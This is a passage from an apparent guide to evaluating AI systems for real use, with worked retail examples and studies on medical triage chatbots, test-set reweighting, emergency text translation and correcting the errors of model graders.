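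So far, the main argument for a brief is that nobody can test for a problem they haven't thought of. A retailer with several refund desks could check whether a brief helps in practice by having one team design a test with a brief and another design one without. After a few months, it would count how many of the actual failures each test had caught in advance.

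## Choosing a measure and a test format that match the use

A context brief states what the retailer cares about, such as correct decisions or staff time. The retailer still has to choose a score to represent it. They also have to choose a test format, which is how they present each case to the assistant and what kind of answer they accept. The choice of score or format can change the result, as a 2026 dispute over a medical chatbot showed.

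### Construct validity and carrying a result over

A test has construct validity if its score reflects what the evaluator means to measure. Suppose the retailer scores the assistant on whether it follows the written returns policy, and it does so on all of 100 requests. Twenty of those requests are exceptions, and in 15 of them a manager would have waived the rules. The assistant scores 100%, although it decides only 85 requests as the managers would want. The score accurately measures compliance with the written policy, but it would be misleading if read as the share of correct decisions.

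Whether a result carries over to another setting is a separate question, which researchers call external validity. The retailer could fix the score by having managers mark every decision and still learn little about December if all the test requests came from a quiet week in June.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) treats validity as a property of the claim someone draws from a score. By that standard, the retailer's 100% is good evidence that the assistant applies the written policy but poor evidence that it handles refunds correctly. Claims often go further than the tests behind them. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found problems in what the benchmarks set out to measure, their tasks and their scoring. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2025) calls for evaluators to choose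 measures that bear on real use and to keep revising them.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Two days later a team at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The team invented 30 cases and wrote each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each version in 16 variations, producing 960 responses. The variations changed the patient's race and gender and sometimes added an obstacle to getting care or a remark that played down the symptoms.

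Three physicians set the correct advice for each case on a four-level scale. For half of the cases, they accepted two neighbouring levels as correct. The table covers the other half, which had a single correct answer.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
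| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Most press coverage led with the 51.6%. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) put it in the headline. The figure is 33 of 64 responses, covering only two illnesses: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33, and in all 28 the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

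When a peer reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The chatbot sent all 128 of those patients to the emergency department. With these included, it missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%, rather than 51.6%. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies in use, because nobody chose the cases to match the emergencies that users have.

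Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, interpreted the results more narrowly in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), saying that the chatbot recognised textbook emergencies but misjudged how long a patient could wait in more complicated ones. That fits the data, but two illnesses are weak evidence for it. The 16 variations add less evidence than they seem to because, as the same reviewer pointed out, most hardly affected the chatbot's advice.

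### The exam format and OpenAI's objection

Each prompt listed the patient's details under headings and asked for an explanation, a confidence rating and one letter from A to D. The chatbot was told to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and was misleading about real use. According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

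The reviewer had already suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and translating its answers into the four levels afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the letters because they make scoring reproducible and leave less to interpretation, but listed the choice as a limitation. They also argued that their test was probably easy. If the chatbot misses 51.6% of emergencies "with clean clinical information", they wrote, it is unlikely to do better with the incomplete accounts that patients give.

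Their own results give that argument little support. More information raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, largely by preventing needless alarm in the mildest cases. But the chatbot missed 56.2% of emergencies with laboratory results and examination findings, and 46.9% without them. It missed ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 responses with the laboratory results and in none of 16 without them. These differences are too small to show that the chatbot catches more emergencies with less information, but they don't suggest that it catches fewer.

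### Repeating the test in other formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much of the error came from the format. They first tested five models on 17 cases that language models had written under a doctor's direction. The models scored 6.4 percentage points higher when the cases were written like patient messages than when they were in the exam format. On an asthma case, three models chose the emergency department in at most 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, but recommended it when they answered in their own words. In March 2026, this looked like a simple rebuttal of the Mount Sinai result.

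By October they had run a better experiment and gotten the opposite result. They gave six leading models the 60 cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues had released. They also rewrote each case as a patient's message without changing the facts, and tested both wordings with both kinds of answer. Two model graders (language models that score other models' answers) converted the free-text answers into letters.

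| Wording of the case | Answer | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Emergencies missed (4 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy varies by less than six points, but the share of missed emergencies triples. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that their earlier claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage does not hold in general.

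The case of ketoacidosis without laboratory results shows where the 50% comes from. When the models had to answer a patient's message with a letter, they chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. In free text, they typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to get. The graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often recorded C, "within 24–48 hours". Every free-text "miss" on the four emergency cases was same-day advice that the graders had recorded as C.

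Whether such advice is a failure is partly a medical question. A doctor who checked a sample of difficult answers rated 20 of 23 as safe. The doctor also disagreed with the benchmark about the correct level of urgency in more than half of the re-examined cases, and did not think the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. One doctor's view of a small sample can't settle the question, and a frightened patient might stop reading at "see someone today".

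### What remains of the original finding

The replication does not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, because it tested other models, without the instructions and features OpenAI adds to the product. It also used only the plain version of each case, leaving out the 15 variations. ChatGPT Health had missed one of the four emergencies in their plain versions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that this result, not 51.6%, should be compared with the 16.7% in their table.

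That comparison relies on a single response per case, and one of those responses seems to have been right by chance. ChatGPT Health sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency department in only 3 of 16 variations, and the plain version was one of the three. The six other models sent the patient there in 12 of 12 runs with the same prompt. Since the variations had no significant effect on missed emergencies, the product probably had a weakness on this case in January that the forced letter does not explain.

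The replication also cannot show whether the format affected the models' advice, the graders' scoring, or both, because the models produced a new answer for each format. Grading the same stored answers under two rules would help separate these effects. For example, one rule could count "go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" as C and another could count it as D.

Both studies also gave the model no reply from the patient, which was OpenAI's complaint. In the replication, 60% of the free-text answers made going to the emergency department depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model receives the same information when it asks. They call this the most important missing experiment. Researchers at Oxford went further and had members of the public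 talk to chatbots.

OpenAI's objection therefore identifies a missing test, but it is not evidence that the product does well in conversation. The January results may also be out of date, because OpenAI has announced Health in ChatGPT, a newer space for medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*).

A finding about suicide risk is less exposed to the argument over letters. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user describes suicidal thoughts, and the banner either appears or it doesn't. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 versions of such cases, 16 times each. Ten versions never triggered the banner. In one case it appeared every time when the message contained no laboratory results and never when the message included normal ones, although the risk of suicide was the same. (Bias tests of hiring models can also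 change their result when someone adds detail to a CV.)

The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had thought of a method, and in 23 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. Nadkarni told Medical Economics that the alerts seemed "inverted relative to clinical risk", but all 23 of the banners in the second group came from a single scenario. The banner was clearly unreliable, which is a serious problem, but there is less evidence that it favoured lower-risk patients.

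### Counting both kinds of error

Requiring chatbots to answer with a letter does not always make them appear to underestimate urgency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) also used one message per case and required one of four letters in reply. They tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases, 28 at each level of urgency. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In 763 of their 786 errors (97.1%), they rated the case as more urgent than it was.

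The result is not directly comparable with the one for ChatGPT Health. The illnesses differ, and the chatbots were told that they were doing psychiatric triage. Each message also contained every fact needed for the right answer and was typically about 560 words long. Few people in a crisis would write such a complete account, so the study doesn't show how well the chatbots would do if they had to ask for the facts.

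The study also shows how relying on a single measure can mislead. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would score perfectly if a hospital counted only missed emergencies, but its advice would be right in 25% of these cases. The real chatbots were right more often, but they still gave overly urgent advice in about 61% of the cases that were not emergencies. When the right advice was to see someone within a week, they gave it only 19.6% of the time.

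How much false alarms matter depends on the setting. Someone alone at night with a relative who is behaving strangely may gladly accept a few unnecessary trips to the emergency department, but a hospital whose department is already crowded might find the same chatbot useless. The context brief therefore has to specify how many false alarms are acceptable for each emergency caught, and the test has to report false alarms and missed emergencies separately.

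Any such score also depends on how much experts agree on the right answer. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 clinicians to rate the cases, two clinicians chose the same level for the same case only 63.1% of the time. In ambiguous cases, a chatbot's answer that differs from the official one may still match some clinicians' answers. The chatbots missed 8.1% of the cases that at least three-quarters of the clinicians called emergencies, which is slightly worse than the main result and harder to dismiss.

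### Caution that disappears in practical advice

Test formats can also make a model look better than it is. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) studied whether models warn users that a correlation may not show cause and effect. In one of six scenarios, a firm's staff wrote reports 40% faster after it adopted generative AI, but the firm had improved its workflow at the same time, so the AI may have had little to do with the speedup.

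Okumura wrote two prompts for each scenario, an academic one to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships" and a practical one to say what management should do, in a form suitable for a meeting. Four models answered each prompt ten times, which gave 480 responses. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause or the lack of a comparison group.

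| Model | Academic prompt | Practical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% |

A company that tested these models with academic questions would conclude that they handle weak evidence carefully, but its managers would then get advice that mostly left out the warning. The models could still produce the warning. When Okumura asked them to reconsider their practical answers "from the perspective of causal relationships", between 73% and 100% of the new answers were cautious.

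The academic prompt makes the test easier because it includes what the grader was looking for. The high scores show that models can find the problem when someone points them towards it, but only the low scores matter for a manager who doesn't know to ask, because they show how seldom models raise it unasked. A company may be able to fix this easily by adding the request for a causal check to the system's standing instructions. Okumura tested the request only as a follow-up in the same conversation, so the company would have to check that it also works as a standing instruction.

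The experiment used only six scenarios, all about the adoption of AI, and all the prompts were in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the tested models, graded the answers. Okumura graded 50 of them without seeing the model's grades and agreed with it on 90%, but all 50 were the model's own practical answers.

The two prompts also differ in several ways, so it is hard to say what removed the caution. In five scenarios, the practical prompt was worded as if the company would act, for instance as a question about how to present a proposal, and only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. In the remaining scenario, it included the question "How should we judge this?", and 34 of 40 responses were cautious. The open question or the subject of the scenario may explain the difference, because Okumura did not try both kinds of question on the same scenario.

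### Changing one feature at a time

A buyer can check for such effects by changing one feature of a test while keeping everything else the same. What matters is whether the decision changes, since a score can move by several points without affecting it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Use the brief to write down the format of use: who writes the input, whether the system can ask questions, what kind of answer it gives and who acts on it.
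2. Run the test in a format as close to that as possible, with the instructions that the deployed system will have.
3. Change one feature, such as the wording, the kind of answer or the chance to ask questions, and run the same cases again.
4. Compare each result with the threshold in the brief.
5. Where the decision changes, read the cases responsible.

The instructions belong in step 2 because they are part of the system. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon it needed attention, one model reached 90.0% accuracy on the patient-style messages. This was the highest accuracy in the study, but it comes from a single run.

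Suppose the retailer tests the assistant on 400 routine requests, with a clerk checking each draft. Under the earlier assumptions, each request takes 2 + 12*e* minutes of staff time on average, where *e* is the share of wrong drafts. The limit of 4.5 minutes therefore allows about 21% of drafts to be wrong. The error rates below are invented.

| Request | Answer | Wrong drafts | Minutes per request | Decision |
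|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy web form | Approve or refuse | 5% | 2.6 | Go |
| Tidy web form | Written reply | 7% | 2.8 | Go |
| Customer's own words | Approve or refuse | 8% | 3.0 | Go |
| Customer's own words | Written reply | 25% | 5.0 | No-go |

If the retailer started with the tidy form and a choice of two answers, and changed one feature at a time, the assistant would pass all three tests and the retailer would miss the problem. The assistant fails only when customers write in their own words and it replies in prose, which is how the retailer means to use it. The replication of the ChatGPT Health test found a similar pattern, with overall accuracy falling noticeably only when patient-style wording was combined with free-text answers. Starting from the format of use exposes the failure, and changing either feature then reverses the decision, which shows the retailer where to look for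 the cause.

The retailer would next read the 100 wrong drafts. Perhaps 70 of them asked the customer for a missing order number, and the grader marked them wrong because they contained no decision. The retailer could then script the customers' replies and let the assistant finish. If the assistant decided 60 of those requests correctly, the share of wrong drafts would fall to 10% and the time to 3.2 minutes, plus any time the clerk spends on the extra message. The assistant would pass unless the extra message added more than 1.3 minutes per request on average.

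Before relying on a model grader for the written replies, the retailer should have two clerks mark a sample independently. Weilnhammer and colleagues did this kind of check with 240 free-text recommendations from their chatbots. Their two human markers agreed with each other 82.6% of the time and with the model grader 81.6%, so the grader agreed with the people about as often as they agreed with each other. If the retailer's grader agreed with the clerks much less often than they agreed with each other, it would need a clearer marking rule.

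In the 100 drafts, the assistant might instead approve refunds for the wrong items or refuse customers who qualify. If so, the decision not to deploy it stands, however well it did on the tidy form.

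## Building a test set from the setting's own cases

A test in the right format can still mislead if it contains the wrong cases. The 400 requests in the last example were all routine, so even a perfect score on them would leave 30% of the refund desk's work untested.

### Cases that differ in kind or in frequency

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a test and the cases that come up at work. (Researchers also use the term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later processes.) The cases can differ in kind, when the test leaves some out, or in frequency, when the test has every kind but in the wrong proportions.

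*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying both forms, includes a model that identified malls, schools and other uses of land in satellite images. It correctly classified 55.3% of the images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. Its overall score on the two regions could fall anywhere between those figures, depending on the share of images from each. Newer models may do much better, but the overall score of any model with uneven results depends on the mix of cases in the test set.

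A buyer can often spot a difference in frequency with little effort. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compares the lengths of about 2.2 million requests to a working system with those in several sets of test traffic. No single set matched the real traffic, though one came close. The comparison needed only counts, so nobody had to read a request. The retailer could likewise compare a test with its own records by order value, language or days since purchase. A mismatch is a useful warning, though a test could match the records on all of these and still be easier than the real work.

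### Drawing, grouping and answering the cases

The retailer should draw its cases from a full year of records, so they include December as well as a quiet week in June. It should pick them at random within each group, because clerks who choose "typical" cases may favour the memorable ones. Each case should contain what the clerk had at the time, such as messages and photographs, but not the eventual decision or the customer's name.

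The groups come from the context brief and are routine requests, exceptions and disputes. The retailer could divide them further if it expects different results within a group. It should then oversample the rare and costly groups, which means including more of their cases than their share of the work would give. The table compares two ways of choosing 400 cases. It assumes the assistant succeeds on 97% of routine requests, 70% of exceptions and 50% of disputes (again, invented rates). The margins are approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

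| Kind of request | Cases, in proportion | Margin | Cases, oversampled | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 280 | ±2.0 | 100 | ±3.3 |
| Exception to policy | 80 | ±10.0 | 150 | ±7.3 |
| Dispute | 40 | ±15.5 | 150 | ±8.0 |
| Overall, on the retailer's mix | 400 | ±2.9 | 400 | ±2.9 |

Oversampling nearly halves the uncertainty about disputes without reducing overall precision. However, the retailer can't use the raw success rate as its estimate of overall accuracy. The assistant would get about 277 of the 400 oversampled cases right, or 69%, which makes it look much worse than it is because hard cases are more common in the test than in the retailer's actual work.

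The vendor will need some examples to adapt the assistant. The retailer can hand over 100 other cases and keep the 400 back until the final run. If the vendor saw the test cases earlier, it could write instructions tailored to them, and the score would overstate success on new requests. All messages about one order belong in the same set. A second round of testing needs fresh cases, since the vendor may have learned from the first round's results, or kept a copy of the requests if the assistant runs on the vendor's computers.

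Clerks and managers should write down the correct answers before they see the assistant's. Past decisions are a starting point, but some were mistakes, and clerks may have decided similar requests differently. Two people can answer each case independently and then discuss any differences. If they still disagree, the retailer can accept both answers, as the physicians in the ChatGPT Health study did with neighbouring levels of urgency. Written answers also help if a language model does the marking later. *Graders should cheat* (2025) found that model graders given information such as reference answers did better than individual human graders on one benchmark, and came close to experts on Olympiad-level mathematics.

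### Reweighting the results

To estimate overall success at work, the retailer multiplies each group's success rate by that group's share of the work and adds the results:

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

Here *w* is a group's share, *s* is its success rate and *k* is the number of groups. Suppose the vendor tested the same assistant on a mix with far fewer hard cases:

| Kind of request | Success rate | Vendor's mix | Retailer's mix |
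|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 97% | 95% | 70% |
| Exception to policy | 70% | 4% | 20% |
| Dispute | 50% | 1% | 10% |
| **Overall success** | | **95.5%** | **86.9%** |

Each total is correct for its own mix of requests. But if the retailer relied on the vendor's figure, it would expect about 455 mistakes in 10,000 requests, when it should expect 1,310, including 1,100 on exceptions and disputes.

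*Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) shows how large this effect can be with real systems. It tests four routers, which are programs that decide which language model should handle a request, and recalculates their scores for five mixes of tasks without rerunning anything. The best router's expected success rate was 74.8% on one mix and 38.5% on a mix dominated by WebArena, where agents operate websites. It led the other three on every mix. A buyer choosing among the four would therefore have picked the same router for any of these mixes, but would have needed to know the mix to judge whether that router was good enough.

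The retailer can also use the formula to estimate how overall success would change with a different mix of requests. If disputes rose to 20% of requests after Christmas and routine requests fell to 60%, overall success would fall to 82.2%. The retailer should set the shares for its main estimate before it sees the results, or someone may choose the mix that lets the assistant pass. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious, so the retailer has to consider their severity separately when it decides whether to deploy the assistant.

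Reweighting works badly when a group has very few cases. If the vendor's test had 400 cases, only four would be disputes, and after reweighting each would account for 2.5 percentage points of the overall score. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) guards against this by checking the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. The usual formula is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is now the weight of a single case, and it would give the vendor's 400 cases an effective sample size of about 159.

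### What reweighting cannot repair

Weighting cannot make up for a kind of case that the test does not contain. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* states this limit for its own method, which covers the types of task in the benchmark but "not absent tasks or arbitrary deployment traffic". Suppose the retailer starts selling gift cards next year, and they account for 5% of requests. If the other groups keep their relative shares, overall success could range from 82.6%, if the assistant fails every gift card request, to 87.6%, if it handles them all correctly. The retailer can invent some gift card requests with its clerks, although these may be easier or tidier than real ones.

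People may also change their behaviour once the system is in use. Customers might learn which words get a refund approved, or ask for refunds more often because it is easier. Records from before the assistant was introduced can't show either change. Weidinger and colleagues compare this to medicine, where doctors may use a drug for untested purposes and some side effects become known only after approval. They recommend monitoring systems after deployment and using the findings to improve the earlier tests. The retailer could do this by adding a sample of new requests to the test set every few months.

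Records also leave out people who couldn't use the old service, a gap that is harder to notice. For example, a text line that works only in English has no record of the messages that residents who don't write in English would have sent.

### A text-to-911 service in 55 languages

In Columbus, Ohio, people can text 911 if they can't safely call. The city added automatic translation in April 2025. In *Columbus Introduces New 911 Capabilities* (2025), the city promised "accurate, actionable translations in 55 languages" and said that residents could text in their native language. It also warned that some mobile carriers supported the feature only for "Latin-based languages", and said it would keep its telephone interpreters.

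*LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) examines the evidence behind the service. Court, a linguistics researcher, and Downing, a social worker, visited the emergency centre in September 2025. Staff told them the software supplier had given the centre no evaluation data. The supplier's stated goal was to respond faster to people who speak little English, but nobody was measuring whether responses were faster. No human translator checked the messages, during an emergency or afterwards.

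Two of Downing's colleagues then tried the service in their native languages, using phrases from real text messages. Both ran into trouble:

- The system was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people rarely use in texts. Dialect words and spellings caused it clear difficulties.
- It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script. Most local Nepali speakers belong to a Bhutanese-Nepali community that texts almost entirely in Latin letters, and the tester was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

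According to Court and colleagues, only AT&T customers could send non-Latin scripts. A Nepali speaker on another network therefore had no script that worked, even though Nepali counted as one of the 55 languages. The person texting might not realise this, because the service did not disclose that software was translating or show which language it had detected.

The visit covered two languages on one day and produced no success rates. It can't show how well the service translates the other 53 languages, and the supplier may have changed the software since. But the small sample doesn't explain the problem with Nepali, because repeating the test won't change the result if the system doesn't recognise the script.

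Other services may do well in some languages. NMRECC (2026), an emergency centre in Massachusetts, reported that a different translation tool had successfully handled a Spanish-speaking caller on a police business line, but that is only one call, in a widely spoken language. Suppliers still advertise the number of languages they cover. Intrado lists more than 76 for its text translation, and Government Technology reports that a newer company, DeskOfficer, offers more than 70. A buyer cannot tell from these counts how well the software translates any of the languages.

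Columbus could not have built a suitable test from its English text messages alone. But interpreters had helped with about 4,000 of the centre's 670,000 calls in 2024, and records of those calls could show which languages people needed and for which emergencies. Community organisations could then have written messages the way their members text. A suitable test set would have held:

- the languages most common in the county, including those missing from the list of 55, to check what happens when the system meets one
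- Arabic dialects, Nepali in Latin letters, misspellings, abbreviations and messages that mix languages
- extra cases in which a small error could send the wrong help, such as addresses, weapons and medicines
- messages sent through each of the main mobile carriers
- the dispatcher's replies, translated back into the resident's language

Interpreters and dispatchers could have judged whether each exchange would get the right help to the right place. Court and colleagues want suppliers to disclose accuracy for each language pair under emergency-like conditions, with human as well as automatic scoring. Separate results matter because the average across all users could be excellent even if the service failed every Nepali speaker. The city should also compare the tool with the interpreters it already provides, because no help at all is too low a standard for comparison.

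### Correcting a model grader's errors

The retailer's clerks can grade 400 answers by hand. If the retailer wants to test 10,000 answers, or repeat the test after every update, it will probably need an AI model to do the grading, and that model's mistakes will affect the score.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe those mistakes with two numbers. The grader's sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of right answers that it accepts. Its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true success rate is θ, the grader will on average report

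*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

Suppose the retailer's grader accepts 98% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. For a true success rate of 86.9%, it reports 0.98 × 0.869 + 0.30 × 0.131 = 89.1%. The overall error is small, but it is much larger for some groups:

| Kind of request | True success rate | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 97% | 96.0% |
| Exception to policy | 70% | 77.6% |
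| Dispute | 50% | 64.0% |
| All requests | 86.9% | 89.1% |

The grader overstates success most where the assistant is weakest, because there are more wrong answers for it to accept by mistake. It slightly understates success on routine requests, where there are more right answers for it to reject by mistake. It also understates improvement, since a 10-point rise in the assistant's true success rate would raise the grader's score by only 6.8 points.

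To correct the score, the retailer solves the equation for θ:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

This gives (0.891 − 0.30) / 0.68 = 86.9%. The retailer must estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ by having people mark some of the same answers, and those estimates add uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with *q*₀ = 0.7, *q*₁ = 0.9 and a raw score of 30%, getting a 95% interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 human-marked answers, however many answers the grader marks.

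### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, corrects the grader's average directly. It works for any set of cheap predictions that comes with a smaller set of trusted measurements. Let *N* be the number of answers that only the grader marks, and *n* the number that both the grader and people mark. The estimate is

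θ̂ = (grader's average on the *N* answers) − (grader's average on the *n* answers − people's average on the same *n*)

The second bracketed term estimates how much higher the grader's marks are than people's, on average. The 95% interval is θ̂ ± 1.96√(σ²₁/*n* + σ²₂/*N*), where σ²₁ is the variance of the difference between the grader's marks and people's, and σ²₂ is the variance of the grader's marks. The interval narrows as the grader's marks match people's more closely.

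Suppose the grader marks 10,000 answers and accepts 89.1%. Clerks mark another 200, chosen at random from the same month, and find 174 right and 26 wrong. The grader accepted 8 of the wrong answers and rejected 4 of the right ones, so it overstates the share of right answers by 4 in 200, or 2 percentage points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 89.1% | ±0.6 |
| Clerks' 200 marks alone | 87.0% | ±4.7 |
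| Correction with *q*₀ and *q*₁ | 87.1% | ±4.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 87.1% | ±3.4 |

The grader alone gives the narrowest margin, but the true rate of 86.9% lies well outside it. Prediction-powered inference does about as well here as 370 marks from clerks would without a grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which methods of this type have a smaller variance than the correction with *q*₀ and *q*₁.

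The advantage depends on how the retailer chooses the 200 answers. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if the share of right answers differs between the human-marked set and the rest. If the retailer had collected 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the method would on average give 75.1% instead of 86.9%. The correction with *q*₀ and *q*₁ would still work, provided the grader makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both sets. A retailer that oversamples disputes can avoid the problem by applying either method within each group and reweighting the results.

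A poor grader does not by itself make prediction-powered inference invalid. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions only fail to make the estimate more precise. But the predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction, so the retailer should not use the same 200 answers to adjust the grader's instructions.

### How reliable current graders are

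Graders do best when the question is narrow. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a grader decided whether a reported software flaw matched a known one. It agreed with two security experts on 48 of 50 findings and was too strict on the other two. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), graders checked software designs against lists of specific criteria. A single grader's mark matched a human reviewer's 89.9% of the time, about as often as the two reviewers matched each other (89.6%).

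*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies, many of which used models that are now old. In the 13 studies that reported a rate of agreement with experts, it ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Agreement was generally higher on well-defined tasks than on open-ended ones. The choice of comparison can matter just as much as the type of task. One grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

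Some disagreement reflects unclear cases more than bad graders. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared a grader with people on 299 answers. The disagreements were concentrated on answers where the people also disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A high rate of agreement can also hide the kind of mistake that matters most. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in health conversations and tested whether four models noticed. Four AI graders and three doctors, including Afrasyab, graded 50 of the answers. A majority of the doctors judged that 27 answers handled the missing text appropriately and 23 did not. GPT-5.5 accepted 26 of the 27 good answers but rejected only 7 of the 23 bad ones, while Grok 4.3, the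 strictest grader, rejected 13. All four graders caught a smaller share of bad answers than the hypothetical grader in the retailer example, which catches 70%.

With GPT-5.5's rates, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 is only about 0.27. Dividing by it would magnify any error in the grader's score almost fourfold, so the corrected result would be of little use without a large number of human marks.

Fifty answers are too few to settle how lenient such graders are, and the result depends on which doctor they are compared with. The two independent doctors approved 52% and 70% of the answers, while the four graders approved between 66% and 84%. Compared with the more lenient doctor, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too generous. Using several graders did not remove the problem, since the stricter doctor rejected about a quarter of the answers that all four approved.

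Afrasyab also found signs that graders favour models from their own company. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own answers, while the other three graders approved 70% of them on average. Part of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 graded every model leniently. Adjusting for that left a gap of about 11 percentage points, though this estimate is too uncertain to be conclusive for a single model. The retailer can reduce the risk by choosing a grader from a different company than the assistant's model.

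Even a carefully corrected grader saves less human work than its speed suggests. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correction can cut the number of human marks needed by more than half. In their experiments, the savings were smaller still. A better grader can save more, but the retailer can only find out whether it has one by having clerks mark some of the answers.

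## Testing whether the model uses the knowledge of the setting

A test set drawn from the retailer's own records can show how often the assistant makes the wrong decision, but not why. One likely reason is that the right decision depends on facts that general training doesn't supply, such as the shop's rules, the exceptions its managers make, who is asking, or which version of a document is in force.

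A model's existing knowledge can even get in the way. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) describes a model that answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly from memory. When the team renamed things in the standard and changed its numbers, the model's score without the document fell to nearly zero because its memory conflicted with the new version. A returns policy that differs from other companies' policies in one clause could cause the same problem.

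The retailer can supply the missing facts through standing instructions, documents or past messages. It then has to test whether the assistant uses the right ones.

### What 15 professionals reported

Moss and colleagues asked people how they handle this problem at work. They recruited through a user-research platform in the United States and Canada. They chose 15 people from the 235 who met their basic criteria, selecting those who used AI often and did different jobs, among them a physician, a radiologist, a pharmacist, an accountant and an animator. Eleven volunteered to show how they used the tools, and the other four did so when asked.

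The tools often worked. The physician pasted in 20 or 30 pages of hospital notes and got back a timeline of the patient's stay. In the transcripts, Moss and colleagues labelled 28 mentions of output that suited the participant's context and 10 instances of trouble.

Some of the trouble was context rot, in which information stays stored after it stops being useful. A biologist had once told ChatGPT that a certain technique suited an experiment, and when the biologist later asked for new ideas, ChatGPT kept recommending that technique. Another participant described a chatbot that suddenly asked about an event it could only have known about from an old Instagram post or flyer.

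Context collapse caused other problems. When the radiologist asked for possible diagnoses for an adult male patient, the chatbot's suggestions included paediatric and uterine conditions. After the radiologist pointed out that the patient was a middle-aged man, the chatbot often produced a more reasonable list. A research analyst who wanted the names of doctors in Canadian nuclear medicine got many physicists, who also have the title "doctor".

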